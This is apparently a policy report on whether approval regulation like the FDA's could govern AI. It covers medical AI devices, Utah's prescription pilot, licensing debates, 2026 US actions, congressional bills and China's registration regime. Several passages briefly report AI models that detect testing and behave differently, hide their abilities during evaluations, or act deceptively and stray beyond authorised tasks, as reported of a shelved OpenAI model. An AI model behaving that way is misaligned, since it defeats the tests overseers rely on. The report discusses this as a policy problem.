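They also differ over software that patients use directly. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper suggests that such software may need tighter controls because patients are less able to spot errors. The Chamber argues that the risk depends on whether anyone checks the output before it affects treatment. The two positions mostly agree in practice, because nobody checks output that goes straight to a patient.

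Doctors and hospitals worry mainly about being left responsible. The AMA called for oversight that depends on risk. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing providers want technology companies to answer for their products' safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. Hospitals have said the same about AI devices in general, and MedTech Dive reports that many lack the resources to monitor them. But a company loses sales if it reports that its product has got worse. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but that in her experience this is "not always happening". The trade the FDA is considering depends on this monitoring.

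Patient advocates think the paper leaves out the products people use most. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not companies market them for health. Under the current rules, Limbic must report data on its therapy calls, but the maker of a general chatbot that people use for the same purpose doesn't have to report anything to the FDA.

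### State experiments

American states license doctors and pharmacists, so a state can let software do work that its own law reserves for them. Utah went furthest in January 2026, when its office for AI policy announced an agreement with Doctronic, which offers an AI doctor online. The agreement lets software renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor's signature. It covers about 190 common medicines and excludes opioids and other controlled drugs, ADHD medication and injections. Each renewal costs $4.

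Renewal is a sensible place to start, since a doctor has already chosen the medicine and patients often run out while waiting for a routine signature. The state also requires doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software handles that class alone. If they found no serious errors in those 250 cases, the true rate would be below about 1.2% with 95% confidence, by the same rule that applies to flying hours. That would still allow up to 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The review can therefore catch a bad system but cannot show that a system is as safe as a careful doctor, so the most important evidence will come from later renewals.

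Doctronic's best-known figure predates the pilot. The company said its software's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Agreement on plans for new complaints is little evidence that the software can renew prescriptions safely, because the danger in renewals is to the rare patient whose kidneys have worsened or who has started a second drug that interacts with the first.

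A state can suspend only its own rules, so federal law still applies to prescribing software if it is a medical device. If the software is practising medicine, the states regulate it. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would settle this question for prescriptions by letting AI prescribe where a state permits it and the FDA has authorised the software.

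States can also lengthen the gap. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy or communicating therapeutically with clients, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. The ban appears to cover calls like Unpacked's, so a company in the federal pilot may still be unable to offer its product there.

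## Would approval work for general-purpose AI models?

Limbic was able to enter the FDA's pilot because it had stated what its therapy calls were for. A general-purpose language model has no stated use, and may write software for one customer, draft legal letters for another, and help a third break into a computer network. A drug trial measures how often a medicine helps people with one disease and how often it harms them. Nobody could run such a trial for everything people do with a general model, so a regulator would have to judge something else.

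The idea of an "FDA for AI" came up at a US congressional hearing in May 2023. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said an agency like the FDA should weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale releases, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested licences for the most powerful models.

### Carpenter and Ezell's argument

Carpenter and Ezell asked in 2024 whether the FDA's method would suit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. Their argument has four steps:

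1. Under approval regulation, the regulator's testing rules and its power to refuse permission reinforce each other. Companies follow the rules because they need the permission, and the permission is informative because it rests on the tests.
2. Drug regulation works this way because certain conditions hold. A molecule is a definite thing, and the regulator knows which companies are developing one. Companies cannot easily hide a trial or sell an unapproved drug widely. Researchers also know the common ways in which drugs do harm, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each occurs.
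3. Frontier AI meets few of these conditions so far.
4. Copying the FDA's regime now would therefore be a mistake, though the conditions may develop.

Regulators would find it hard to define the product they were approving, because customers can retrain a general-purpose model or give it new tools, and either change can alter its risks. Evidence would also be harder to pool than it is for a drug, where thousands of patients take the same pill, because reports from thousands of differently modified copies of a model may have little in common.

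The harms of general-purpose AI models are more uncertain than a drug's side effects, because nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of them and there may be others nobody has imagined. Developers look for dangers partly by red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that banks and their supervisors run. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

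Testing a sample of requests cannot rule out catastrophic replies. Suppose testers send a model 100,000 varied requests and get no catastrophic reply. By the rule used earlier for flying hours, the true rate is below three in 100,000 with 95% confidence. If users send 100 million requests a day, that still allows up to 3,000 such replies daily. Testers can easily run more tests, but the limit holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, and attackers look for requests that nobody tested.

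Some risks may also arise before a model is sold. A drug that fails its trials goes unused, but a thief can copy an unreleased model and use it. Approval only at the point of sale would come too late to prevent this, so Carpenter and Ezell raise the question of approving large training runs or data centres. A company could also move its work to a country with weaker rules.

Enforcement is difficult even for drugs. Five years after the FDA's 2008 approvals, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they owed (31%). US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

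These objections vary in strength. The objection about hidden developers is fairly weak for now, as Carpenter and Ezell partly accept, because training a frontier model takes huge data centres that officials could detect. The difficulty of defining the product matters less for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since the developer controls every copy. The uncertainty about harm is the most serious objection, and it has probably grown since 2024. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the FDA's oversight of AI devices as strong on accountability, though the ratings are one researcher's judgement, and notes that FDA reviewers can still assess most of these narrow systems. Recent frontier models, however, can detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, a longer test will not necessarily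 catch the flaw.

Carpenter and Ezell think governments can learn to regulate AI the way the FDA learned to regulate drugs. The American drug law of 1906 let officials act only after a product was on sale, and advance review came decades later, once pharmacology and statistics had developed. Registration, incident reports and standard tests for AI could likewise supply the definitions and data that a later approval regime would need. They see one serious problem with this approach, which is that drug regulators learned partly from disasters, and a first disaster with AI might be too severe to recover from.

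### The case for a gate

The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation critical of the technology industry, made a more favourable case in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It traced the FDA's influence to the agency's control of market entry. Because companies need approval, they produce evidence that would otherwise not exist, and they have to show that their products are effective as well as safe. AI Now also thought that FDA-style rules would suit some parts of the AI supply chain better than others.

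The efficacy argument for approval has support in the history of drug regulation, since many older products failed the FDA's later review. It applies best where buyers cannot judge quality for themselves, as with software that screens job applicants or predicts crime. It applies less to a general chatbot, because a programmer soon notices whether it writes working code. For general models, the case for requiring approval therefore rests mainly on preventing harm to people other than the user.

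*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme for only the largest AI projects, based mainly on the FAA's type certificate for aircraft. A company would need permission to begin a large training run and again to deploy the model, and scrutiny would continue after launch. The first permission addresses the risk of theft, which a check only before deployment would miss.

The proposal identifies five difficulties:

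- companies might deploy models without permission
- officials would have to specify what makes a model ready
- experiments on models would have to be reliable
- safe models would have to be filtered out before the process begins
- the paperwork would have to stay small

The second is a problem that aviation has not solved for its most critical functions. If lawmakers created the two gates before anyone had agreed on a test, no company could know when its application was complete. Officials would either refuse everything or decide each case on their own judgement.

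### The case against licensing

Soon after the 2023 hearing, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two American critics of technology regulation, opposed the idea in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. They argued that making developers get permission first slows innovation, raises its cost and favours large companies that can afford the process. They also argued that courts and existing agencies can already act against harmful products.

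The evidence supports critics who say that approval is costly and that the burden falls most heavily on small companies. In Rogers's device study, lighter rules brought many more submissions, especially from the smallest companies. *Certified Safe* suggests the usual remedy, which is to regulate only the largest developers. That protects start-ups, but a growing company would still face the full cost when it crossed the threshold.

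The argument that existing law is enough is weaker for the worst cases. Rogers's results suggest that the threat of lawsuits can improve safety, but mostly where the victim can identify the cause and the company can pay. Both conditions may fail if a model helps someone make a weapon. Carpenter and Ezell add that medicine and many other fields use both approval and liability, so the usefulness of lawsuits does not show that approval is unnecessary.

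A newer objection is foreign competition. In late June 2026, OpenAI limited its newest models to selected partners at the US government's request. Three weeks later, on 17 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched the leading American models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, responded that "this is how you lose the AI race". The objection is strong against a long review of models whose equivalents anyone can soon download from abroad, but weaker against a review of a few weeks, which gives companies time to fix the security holes that a new model could find.

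### What the United States has now

No American law requires companies to get approval before releasing a general model, but the government has acted as if it had some power to approve releases. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to let officials assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

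The Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company worked with regulators and added a new filter to stop attempts to exploit security flaws, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that access began to return on 1 July, a little over two weeks after the block.

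A more regular system may have followed. In July, unnamed sources told CNBC that the White House would decide which companies could use new models early, and that these limited releases would need explicit government approval. An official denied this and said that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies" (CNBC, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about how a company becomes a "trusted partner" with early access.

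Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that on 29 September the White House announced another order and an accord with the industry, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The new Super Intelligence Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

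This informal system is in some ways harder to plan for than the FDA's. A drug maker knows the standard of evidence, the deadline and the procedure after a refusal. An AI developer in 2026 has had a suggested maximum of 30 days and an unpublished framework, and has seen officials block a model anyway. The waits have been short, but companies have no published rule from which to predict the next one.

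### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would put such powers into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the draft Senate negotiators were discussing in September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The table adds a fourth proposal, which would ban the most advanced systems outright.

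| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Rule before release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Newly introduced in the Senate | Approval required | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Discussion draft in the House | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | New version of a July bill | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Independent organisations |
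| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Introduced in September | Superintelligence banned permanently | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to the FDA's model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Schiff had already endorsed independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), where he also argued that letting social media companies regulate themselves had failed.

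The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, was a bipartisan bill covering transparency, outside audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally signed on to the revised version.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three regulatory proposals. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would cover some of the danger from unreleased models. Officials could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

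None of these proposals is likely to become law this year. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and every pending bill lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the prospects for a new version, though President Trump could still veto it. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in July 2027, most of its measures would not start until January 2029.

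Existing laws elsewhere mostly require disclosure, and neither California nor the European Union makes developers wait for permission to release a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that how the state applies the law will influence other governments. The European Union requires makers of the most powerful models to notify the Commission, assess serious risks and report incidents.

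### China's registration regime

China already runs an approval system for general-purpose chatbots. Under rules that took effect on 15 August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, a company cannot lawfully launch until officials accept its registration, although they call the process filing.

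The company first tests its own service and sends the results to the provincial office, which checks them and passes the file to the national regulator. A technical standard from February 2024 sets the passing criteria. Reviewers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable to them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

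China therefore has a published test that companies can prepare for, which aviation lacks. But the test mainly covers content, such as political material, discrimination and false information. A model could pass it and still be able to find security holes in software. China's regime shows that a state can run an approval process for general-purpose models, but not that the process prevents the harms that worry American lawmakers.

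China's regulator publishes lists of registered services without their application dates, so nobody can calculate a median wait. Chinese advisers who help with applications commonly quote waits of several months. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, 168 days after demonstrating it on 16 March. That is close to the 151-day median for AI devices cleared in the United States, but Baidu spent most of those 168 days waiting for the rules to take effect. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year.

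Several exemptions limit the delay. Companies don't have to register tools they use only internally, and an app built on a registered model needs only a lighter registration with the local office. The rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can sell access abroad without waiting. Kimi K3 is evidence that the regime has not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier, but it isn't evidence of how much sooner Chinese users would have received such models without the regime.

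### Companies as their own gatekeepers

Developers also run their own safety checks before release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited perhaps a month longer for an upgrade.

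A company can review its own model before release faster than any regulator can, because its staff already have full access to the model and no application waits in a queue. It can also release a model in stages. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to a small group of partners.

These gates are weak because the company decides how strict they are and can change its mind. Like the private firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it bears all the losses from a delay but only part of the harm from a bad release. The GPT-6.1 decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes reject its own product, but it is little evidence of how many flawed models have passed, since outsiders usually learn only what a company chooses to publish.

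A law could use these tests without repeating them. It could require each developer to file its release standard in advance and report every result, including failures, much as drug companies register trials before they know the outcome. Officials could then run their own checks while the company ran its tests. Any overlap would reduce the delay that regulation adds, because the company would have spent that time testing anyway.

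### What a regulator could approve

A review as long as the FDA's would rarely finish while a model was still new. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners on 26 June 2026. If it had applied that day to release the model generally, a 151-day review would have ended on 24 November, after OpenAI had released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A 372-day review, the median for a first-of-its-kind AI device, would end in July 2027. A 30-day review would have ended on 26 July 2026, while GPT-5.6 was still recent.

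A regulator therefore needs to approve something that lasts longer than a single model version, such as the developer's procedure. The company would describe its tests, pass marks and monitoring, and the regulator would review them once and then audit the results, as the FDA does with change plans for AI devices. This approach is fast, but like aircraft software certification, it cannot show that the requirements were sensible.

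The regulator could instead approve a range of capability. A new model could be released after a short check if standard tests showed that it could do nothing much more dangerous than models already on sale. It would need a full review only if it crossed a set line, such as being able to break into well-defended networks without human help. Small upgrades would then be approved quickly, much as devices with a predicate are. To avoid the long chains of equivalence behind surgical meshes, the regulator would have to compare each model with a fixed baseline, not with the previous version. The scheme would also fail if a model hid its abilities during tests.

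Approving each use would keep the existing system for medicine, aircraft and cars, where regulators already know which harms to look for. But it would miss misuse of the general model, because criminals would not apply for approval. *Certified Safe* proposes approving the training run, which would be early enough to prevent theft of a dangerous model, but officials would have to judge a system that did not yet exist.

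Combining an approved procedure with a capability line seems the most workable approach for models that run on their developer's servers. The company can withdraw such a model everywhere at once, as the June block showed, so a wrong approval does harm for a shorter time and a brief review is easier to justify. Nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights, so a wrong approval is permanent. The case for a longer review before release is therefore much stronger if such a model has crossed the capability line.
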